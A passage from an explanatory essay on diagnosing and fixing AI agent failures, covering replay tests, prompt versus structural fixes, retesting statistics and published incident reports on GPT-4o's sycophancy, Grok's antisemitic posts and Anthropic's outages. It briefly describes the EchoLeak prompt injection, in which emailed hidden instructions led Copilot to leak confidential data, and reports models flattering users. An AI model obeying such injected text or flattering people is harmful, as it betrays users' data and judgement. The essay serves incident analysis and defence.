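Even then the diagnosis could be wrong. One planted rule required the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the scoring required "5". In six of the 12 cases based on this rule, the diagnosis was that the model had not followed the rule, when following it had caused the failure. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two made the rule firmer.

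A rising score is weak evidence that the diagnoses are right. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite agents' code after a failure. An analysis of 145 of these edits in public logs found that they repaired the failure that prompted them 8.3% of the time, and the agent's other failures 11.6% of the time. In the main run on programming tasks, a typical edit repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. The best agent still reached a score of 50%, and a simulation showed that selecting the best of many edits with no average benefit would be enough to produce that score. A support team that keeps whatever seems to help could improve its agent in the same way while recording the wrong causes in its incident files.

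### How many instructions an agent can follow

Each new line also adds to the instructions the model must follow at once. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between one and twenty simple instructions, such as a word limit, a required heading or an answer in JSON. The models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

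These numbers are too pessimistic for a carefully written prompt, because the researchers drew the instructions at random and some contradicted each other. For example, an answer can't have at most 50 words and also at least 150, and the JSON instruction was incompatible with nine others. But about 12% of the compatible pairs also failed more often than expected from the instructions' separate success rates. Having a strong model merge and reorganise the instructions raised GPT-5-mini's rate by 11 points and Gemini's by 3, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet.

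*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes the general decline as robust and says that several studies have replicated it. Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, according to earlier measurements that Kutomanov (2026) reviews in *Instruction Capacity*. In conversations about images, models met 81% of the requirements in force at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22 percentage points. When a prompt already contains the right instruction, having the scaffolding repeat it at the right moment may therefore work better than adding another.

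These tests use simpler rules than a refund policy does. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) acknowledges that its tests cover simple rules about keywords, length and format, and leave out if/then rules and multi-step procedures. Refund policies consist almost entirely of such rules and procedures. Kutomanov cites a benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications, which include conditional rules. On that benchmark, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the long instructions.

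The evidence on adding instructions is mixed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions of coding agents that found no significant effect from the length of the instruction file, its order or conflicting instructions. For Sonnet 4.6, going from one instruction to twenty lowered the score by about two points per added instruction, partly because some combinations were impossible to follow. Adding a twenty-first line to a support prompt is therefore unlikely to do much harm in itself, but teams rarely stop at one. In a survey of 99 practitioners that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites, 78% said they changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

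### Prompt changes compared with structural changes

The researchers who developed MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, also ran early repair experiments. They tested clearer descriptions of the agents' roles and changes to the architecture. Pakhomov and Nijkamp put the gains from the design changes at 9.4% and 15.6%, but the MAST researchers concluded that simple fixes were not enough to make such systems reliable.

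*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) returned to the same problem and used AI to search for better designs. The original system completed 40% of a set of programming tasks. Changes to the agents' definitions and communication raised this to 47%. A search that could add steps for verification and communication found a design that completed 53%. When the search could also change the number and types of agents, it produced a design without verification, and success fell to 30%. Structural changes therefore had both the best and the worst result, and the six-point gap between 47% and 53% is weak evidence that they work better than changes to the agents' definitions.

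Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites two other results that suggest making changes outside the prompt. In one, turning written instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. In the other, a system that automatically improves coding agents got most of its gains from tools, memory and the code between the model and its tools, rather than from edits to the system prompt.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five past failures with and without their fixes, three times each. Without an automatic check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left outdated numbers in the documentation in all three runs. With the check, neither of the two completed runs did, because the check rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the lines to correct. A written rule against overestimating how long a task would take did worse on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs both with and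 without the rule. This comparison is only suggestive because there were so few runs. The two failures were also very different, since an automatic check can count files but can't tell in advance how long a task will take.

A shop choosing between adding a prompt line and changing its documents or tools would want to see both used to repair the same failed support conversations, then tested on new customers. None of these experiments made that comparison. Until one does, the case for structural fixes rests on programming work, where automatic checks are unusually easy to write, and on the fact that code runs whether or not the model follows its instructions.

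### Prompt optimisers

The best evidence that prompt repair can work comes from programs that do it automatically. *GEPA* (2025) presents a method in which a language model reads an agent's runs, describes what went wrong and proposes new instructions. The program tests these and builds on the ones that do well. Across six tasks, improving the instructions with GEPA worked better than changing the model's weights with GRPO, the training method that gives every turn in a run the same credit. GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, using up to 35 times fewer runs. It also beat the leading earlier prompt optimiser by more than 10%.

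The second study by He shows when to expect such gains. It compared GEPA with two simpler procedures that revise the instructions eight times and keep a revision only if the score on a separate set of questions does not fall. When the instructions contained a planted rule to round results to the nearest ten, all three procedures removed it. Scores on new questions then rose by 14.4 points with GEPA and by 14.5 and 13.3 points with the other two. When the instructions contained no planted error, scores fell by 0.3 points with GEPA and rose by 0.4 and 0.6 points with the others. The study used only one small model and four GEPA runs per condition, so it doesn't contradict the results in the GEPA paper, but it does suggest that an optimiser can do little when the instructions aren't the problem.

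Feedback may also matter less than it seems. In earlier work he cites, prompt optimisation worked about as well with deliberately wrong feedback, apparently because the gains came from generic advice and from testing the candidates. GEPA's success is therefore weak evidence for writing one line and not testing it, as the refund reviewer did, because an optimiser tests its candidates on many tasks and discards most of them.

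### When to edit the prompt

A prompt edit is the right fix when these conditions hold:

- Replays from the first turn, with the line and without it, show that it raises the success rate enough for the deployer's purposes.
- The agent has the information and the tools it needs to follow the instruction.
- The same gap in the instructions lies behind a number of failures, so the gain is likely to outweigh whatever the edit breaks.
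- The deployer can live with an occasional lapse, or something other than the model limits the damage.

Suppose the shop's agent answers Spanish-speaking customers in English because nobody has told it to use the customer's language. The model can write Spanish, the missing instruction affects many conversations, and a reply in the wrong language does little harm. Adding one line of instruction should be enough, and anything more elaborate would waste money.

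The refund line in the prompt is a weaker fix. It raised the success rate in the replays to only 25%, the agent may be unable to tell which policy is current, and each lapse can cost $180. It still makes sense as a stopgap for the afternoon, while someone clears the index and adds a cap. A worker who can change only the prompt should add the line, pass the other fixes to someone who can make them, and keep the case open.

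### Checking the fix

The shop should first replay the incident with the lasting version of the fix, not the hand-made correction from the diagnosis. It also needs placebo replays for comparison and has to confirm that restored runs behave like the original. Li and colleagues, who edit the model's input, start with a shorter test that samples only the next decision, several times with the old input and several times with the new one. If the agent still doesn't open the order after the change, there is little point in running the conversation to the end.

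A fix that works on the incident may not work on other conversations, so the reviewer next tests it on conversations they did not look at while designing it. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a round of changes raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 10.5 points on the search questions used to design them but lowered it by 6.1 points on questions that were not used.

The fresh conversations should vary the customer as well as the order. Huo and colleagues recommend borrowing metamorphic testing from software engineering, in which the tester checks a relation that should hold between several runs instead of comparing a reply with one expected text. For the same late order, the refund should be $20 whether the customer says four days, nine days or two weeks, and whether the customer is polite, furious or hard to understand. Kutomanov cites a test that shows how much small changes of wording matter.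 It gives credit for a task only if the model also solves close variants of it. Scores dropped by up to 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model.

Some test customers should be unrelated to the incident, such as one who asks where a parcel is, one who reports a broken machine, and one whose delivery really is nine days late. Testing with them shows whether the new line or limit disrupts conversations that used to go well.

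The next step is regression testing, which means rerunning old cases to see whether a change has broken them. The shop can keep a collection of past conversations, both ordinary successes and repaired failures, and rerun them before each release. In He's experiments, a simple version of this helped the small model Phi-4-mini. Whole rewrites of its instructions broke 14.0% of the answers it had been getting right. The share fell to 9.6% when the procedure tried up to three revisions and rejected any that lowered the score on a separate set of questions.

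Because an agent's replies vary, these results are harder to interpret than those of ordinary software tests. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on each of 100 old conversations, about five will fail with nothing changed, so seven failures after an edit would not prove that the edit made the agent worse. The shop should run the old and new versions side by side and look for a difference larger than chance would explain. It should also score the results from the ledger wherever it can. In one study that Kutomanov describes, a model acting as judge passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21.3%. Huo and colleagues say that no widely accepted standard exists for how many old cases are enough.

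Suppose that 20 fresh conversations all end well. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

With no failures at all, the agent could therefore still be failing about one customer in seven. An agent that fails 10% of the time would pass this test 12% of the time. For other numbers of conversations without a failure, the bounds are:

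| Conversations, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

When the number of conversations is large, dividing 3 by it gives nearly the same answer. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi warns that three clean runs can't show that a failure is gone, and the row for three shows why. These bounds assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, but conversations with simulated customers may not.

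After release, the shop can gather the remaining evidence from real customers. It can compare each refund with the order record and the policy in force, and count refused payments, handovers and complaints for a few weeks before and after the change. If 40 customers a week ask about late deliveries, a 5% failure rate means two wrong refunds a week, which is too few to notice by chance but easy to find by checking the ledger. The shop should also monitor the fix itself, because it can cause new problems. To stop agents from editing outdated copies, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that synchronised files in the background. It kept running while agents were working, set their unsaved edits aside 197 times, and sometimes caused conflicts in the middle of a session.

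Fixes need retesting, particularly when the deployer switches to a new model. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent completed four of the tasks, and three of those failures did not occur even without their fixes. Meanwhile, the collection of rules had grown from about 4,900 words to 15,100 in 41 days. All 30 replays together took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, the shop can afford to test whether its line about current policies still has any effect once the withdrawn policy is no longer in the index, and delete the line if it doesn't.

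## Writing the incident report and judging published ones

After choosing its fixes, the shop has to replace the reviewer's original entry, "cause: missing instruction", with a fuller account of what happened.

AI companies have published reports about failures of their own products, and some of these reports are much better than others. A reader can judge most of them by asking what cause the company named, how it established that cause, what it changed, and whether the problem came back.

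### OpenAI and the flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Within about a week, people at the company had given three different explanations. The first was about the prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, an employee, wrote that OpenAI had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and had now found an antidote. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared the prompts from before and after the fix. The earlier one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of the conversation. Fortune (2025) reported on a similar comparison by the hacker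 who said they had extracted the prompts. Anyone who stopped there could have concluded that one sentence in the prompt was the single cause of the failure.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* then attributed the problem to training that relied too much on short-term user feedback. The longer account of 2 May gave another explanation. The update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model too flattering. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

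OpenAI edited the system prompt late on the Sunday night and began restoring the old model on the Monday. Restoring the old model took about 24 hours. This was a sensible use of a prompt edit, because it was a quick attempt to limit the damage and the company didn't treat it as a complete fix.

The evidence for the combined cause is weaker. Restoring the old model removed every change at once, so it can show that something in the update was responsible but not which changes. To identify them, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with some changes left out, which costs far more than replaying a conversation. It published no such test and appropriately hedged its explanation with "may have". The answer would have been useful because, if the flattery required several changes together, OpenAI might have been able to stop it by removing one and keeping the others.

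The account best explains why the update was released. No test before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, so OpenAI launched it. The company called this "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model first. The report was written a week after the incident, too early to answer the fourth question, whether the trouble came back, and it sets no date for answering it.

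### xAI and the lines in Grok's prompt

The reports on xAI's chatbot Grok are a good test of the prompt diagnosis because the instructions in these cases did contain harmful text.

In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and had got around the company's code review. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not say exactly what had changed or how the change had got past review. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

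The third incident began on the night of 7 July, when an update to other code that Grok depends on brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI paused it. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what difference it makes. It singled out three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo any hate speech in the same thread.

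This is much better evidence than the refund reviewer had, since xAI changed the instructions and observed the result. But the statement gives no success rates and no comparison with an unchanged prompt. It also leaves unclear whether each line did harm alone or only in combination, so another company couldn't tell which of the three are safe to use. xAI could have reported all of this in a small table.

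The prompt diagnosis probably explains how Grok came to write those replies, but it is incomplete. A bot that mirrors a thread's tone writes hateful replies only if the thread is hateful, so the users' posts contributed as well. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, which mirroring alone doesn't explain. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a different line, which xAI had added to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend and which said that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek thought that Grok's training and the material it aggregates had likely played a role too. That article appeared before xAI published its experiments, and the evidence that the public line contributed is mostly its timing.

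The prompt diagnosis explains much less well how the lines got there. The checks that xAI promised in May concerned employees who edit the prompt, but in July the lines arrived through a code update. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system. Running the bot on a few hundred hostile threads before every release could have caught the problem however the lines arrived, but the statement gives far more detail about the wording than about testing.

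A second incident followed within days. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes xAI's 15 July explanation that the new Grok 4 model, which had no surname, searched the web when users asked for one, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. The meme had come from the first incident. xAI edited the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk or xAI. The edited prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, so xAI evidently didn't share Czopek's suspicion of that line.

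Anyone who checked only that the three lines were gone would have recorded the July fix as a success. A check for recurrence has to cover the harm, in this case antisemitic replies, as well as the cause named in the first report.

### Anthropic's overlapping faults

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found three separate infrastructure bugs, unrelated to the prompt, that overlapped in time and affected different models. Anthropic said this produced a confusing mix of reports that "didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

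One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A second, a misconfiguration, corrupted the output of three models for four days to just over a week. The third was a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. It affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

The routing bug shows how a second change can turn a minor fault into a serious one. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's account, gives the figures. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. On 29 August the company changed how it spread requests across its servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

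The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages probably went there too. A deployer reading such a conversation would have seen an agent perform badly from the start and not recover, which looks just like a model relying on its own earlier mistakes. If the deployer had added a line to the prompt on 3 September and rerun the conversation on the 5th, the agent might well have done better because Anthropic had corrected the routing on the 4th. Placebo replays run alongside the edited ones would have revealed this, because the unchanged agent would have improved too.

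Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, refers to more than one root cause and a mitigation for each. The company announced the fixes on 12 September, continued to monitor them, and closed the incident on the 17th. Of the reports discussed here, this is the easiest to check against events, because each bug has its own dates, affected models and repair.

Complaints about quality returned the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of them to three separate changes affecting Claude Code and two related products, all resolved by 20 April 2026. Customers who used the models directly through the API weren't affected, which helped narrow the search. One change limited how much the agent wrote.

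InfoQ (2026) argues that a user's successful workaround validates the diagnosis of that limit, but this claim is too strong. The user blamed the system prompt together with the model's training and listed five ways they did harm, including an instruction to be "short and concise" that led the agent to skip rereading its source material. One person's better results after a workaround are encouraging, but they can't show which of the five problems contributed to the failure.

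Customers had another month of worse answers, but the causes that Anthropic gave in 2026 include none of the 2025 bugs, so by a narrow definition nothing had recurred. InfoQ reports that neither Anthropic's internal tests nor its staff's own use of the product had caught any of the three problems. Other companies also depend on complaints. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

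### What an investigator needs to know

Outsiders can't check most of these accounts because they don't have the logs. The framework by Ezell and colleagues is useful here because it matches each type of cause with the records that would help confirm it. The table applies the framework to the refund.

| Type of cause | What it covers | In the refund case | Records that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | No line about current policies | Prompts, logs of the scaffolding, system documents, records of changes |
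| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the available information | The customer's wrong figure, the withdrawn policy, the refund tool's lack of a limit | User messages, search results, details of each tool and its state |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decisions, actions | The agent confirmed nine days without opening the order | Written reasoning, replies, tool calls |

The four kinds of cognitive error follow the order in which an agent works. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation) or not realise that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out the code that handles errors (action). They use "cognitive" as a label for visible flaws in behaviour,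 without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

These errors arise from the other two types of cause, so "the agent misunderstood the policy" is a poor place to end a review. It doesn't identify anything the shop can change. The boundaries between the types are also blurry, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor wherever it best helps people find a remedy. The framework generates hypotheses, which someone then has to test.

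Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how little an outsider can establish. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and the reply, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user or had recognised it as an attack and obeyed anyway. Each possibility needs a different repair. Copilot's written reasoning might help to decide between them, although a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer.

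The report itself should include the exact version of the model, settings like temperature, a description of each tool and what it allows the agent to do, and the parts of the log that contain nothing private. The company should keep the rest of this information for investigators, including complete logs of every component, a record of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident.

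In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some customers. A shop that discovers its overpayments in the quarterly accounts would find the vendor's logs gone, so it should keep its own logs long enough to cover a full accounting period, subject to privacy law.

### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues described the Act in 2026, these are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

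- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline for notifying the authorities is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. A $180 overpayment would fall far short of the definition of a reportable incident, and so would a near miss.

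Few investigations finish in two days, so the European Commission's reporting template starts with the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" and leaves definite root causes to the final report.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that makers of general-purpose models can sign. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, from 2025, which asked for more detail than the template does. Signatories would report the chain of events as far as they could reconstruct it, along with a root-cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet explained how to carry out such an analysis. That wording comes from a draft, so a company that has signed the Code should work from the final text.

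Asking for "the likely cause" on a form probably encourages people to give a single answer when the evidence is weakest. If OpenAI had filled in such a form on the day it began restoring the old model, it might well have named the system message. By the end of the week, it blamed a combination of changes to training. But a form's wording doesn't by itself determine how many causes people name. Hong Kong's hospitals named an average of 2.4 causes per report under the heading of root-cause analysis. The greater danger is probably that nobody revises the first answer, and requiring a final report helps only if someone investigates in the meantime.

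Other forms allow for several causes. On the form proposed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reporters state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from categories such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse. On the template by Sidhu and colleagues, reporters first describe what the system did, without explaining why. They can then tick any number of suspected factors, including the data, the model, user behaviour and gaps in company policy.

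This is an improvement, but a nervous reporter could tick every box. The list would be more useful if each factor came with supporting evidence. Sidhu and colleagues describe an older classification scheme that marks each label as "known" or "potential", and even that small addition would separate tested factors from suspected ones.

### A report on the refund

A report on the refund could fit on two pages. It starts with a timeline, which should begin before the customer's first message. Otherwise it leaves out the standing conditions, and the incident seems to begin with the agent.

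- November: the shop replaces its late-delivery policy. The old version stays in the search index.
- 3 March: a customer writes that an order came nine days late. The agent confirms this without opening the order (turn 2), applies the old policy (turn 4), promises $200 (turn 6) and pays it (turn 8). The order record shows four days, for which the current policy allows $20.
- 4 March: a reviewer adds a line to the prompt about checking that policies are current.
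- 10 March: the other fixes go live.

Explanations go in the part after the timeline, not in the timeline itself. That part lists each factor with its evidence, the matching fix and the team responsible. Each percentage is the share of replays that ended in a correct refund. With no changes, the share was 5%.

| Factor | Evidence | Fix | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn policy in the index | Tested: 45% without it | Delete it and look for others | Policy team |
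| Agent repeated "nine days" | Tested: 15% when corrected | Code that adds the order record to the agent's input | Engineering |
| No prompt line about current policies | Tested: 25% with the line | Keep the line for now, and test on 7 April whether it still helps | Support team |
| No limit on the refund tool | Ledger only, no replays | Cap of $50 per order without approval | Payments team |
| Customer's wrong figure | Order record only, no replays | None, since customers will go on making mistakes | – |

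The report then gives the results of combined changes. Repairing the policy and the statement raised the share to 90%, and adding the prompt line raised it to 95%. A reader who saw only the table would probably drop the fix for "nine days".

The next part lists what the shop did not test. The replays used the customer's recorded messages, so nobody knows how a customer would respond to an agent that disputed the nine days. The shop also did not replay the conversation from the start with the new prompt line, or check how the agent explains a refund that the cap has blocked. Published reports seldom include such a list, although it would take only a few sentences.

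The last part sets a date for checking whether the problem has returned. On 7 April, four weeks after the fixes go live, a named person compares every refund issued since then for a late delivery with the order record and the policy in force. Any overpayment counts as a failure, whatever caused it. At 40 such customers a week, there would be 160 refunds. If all were correct, the shop could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 2%.

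A language model could reasonably draft the report's timeline, but the evidence for each factor should come from the replays and the shop's records. Palcuie (2026), an engineer who works on reliability at Anthropic, finds in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that models are excellent at reading logs during an incident but still have trouble telling causation from correlation.

### How deep a review should go

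Most failures don't deserve two pages. The full procedure, with several readers, replays of combined changes and a written report, makes sense if one of these applies:

- The harm was serious or impossible to undo, or would have been if someone hadn't stepped in.
- The same kind of failure has come back after a fix.
- Many conversations fail in the same way, even if each one costs little.
- The proposed fix is expensive, or affects many conversations that now go well.

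For anything else, a short review is enough. The reviewer confirms the failure from the records, writes a few lines of timeline, lists every factor that comes to mind and makes any easy, reversible fix that seems sensible. The reviewer then records the cause as "suspected, not tested" so that later readers don't mistake a guess for a finding.

The first refund of this kind would get a short review, and the shop should start the full review by the third. Three is a judgement, and a bank would presumably choose a lower number. Counting the repeats matters more than the exact threshold, so a shop should look through its short reviews together every month or so. Sidhu and colleagues report the argument that minor AI incidents should be collected too, because some harms look insignificant individually but severe in total.

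The cost of replays is often a weak reason to skip the tests. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, on different tasks, cost about 12 cents each. At that price, the shop's 1,600 replays would cost about $190, slightly more than the overpayment. That is too much for one ticket but very little for a recurring problem. Comparing only the prompt line with a placebo, at 49 replays each, would cost about $12. Setting up copies of the ledger and the search index takes far more work, but the shop has to do most of it only once. After that, even a short review can include a quick test of the most obvious possible cause.

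### Accountability when there are many causes

A manager may worry that if a report lists five contributing factors (the archive, the prompt, the tool, the agent and the customer), nobody will be held responsible for the $180. Some reports do deserve this criticism, because they list vague "organisational factors" without specifying who should do what by when.

But how many causes a failure had is a separate question from who should answer for it. The shop decided to let an agent pay refunds without a limit, so it is responsible for the result whatever the replays show. Inside the shop, the longer report makes more people answerable than the original diagnosis of "missing instruction", which implicated, at most, whoever wrote the prompt. Under that diagnosis, the policy team would never have heard that its withdrawn documents were reaching customers, and the payments team would have had no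 reason to add a cap. The table lists something for each of four teams to fix, and somebody will check on 7 April whether they have done it.

The same is true of the public cases. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers called xAI's failure to take reasonable measures against hate speech "reckless" and treated the July posts as part of a pattern that included a May comment doubting the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Their complaint doesn't depend on which lines of the prompt caused the July posts.

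Naming a single cause can protect the people in charge. In May, xAI blamed an unauthorised change, which puts the fault on whoever made it. If that person knowingly broke the rules, xAI has good reason to discipline them. But someone also ran a review process that one person could get around, three months after the company had given a similar explanation for an earlier incident. A report that stops at the unauthorised change leaves out whoever ran that process. OpenAI's account is better in this respect. OpenAI names no individuals, but it identifies the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts and accepts that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

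Discipline should have its own procedure, as it does under England's new framework for patient safety, because people who expect punishment are less likely to volunteer what they know. An AI agent's logs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because only the person who left the old policy in the index can explain why they did.

Companies have a similar reason to withhold information. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about legal liability can discourage detailed reports. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that governments clarify who is liable and make voluntary reporting easier. They also suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. To be paid, a deployer would then have to give evidence for its diagnosis, and "cause: missing instruction" would probably not satisfy the insurer.
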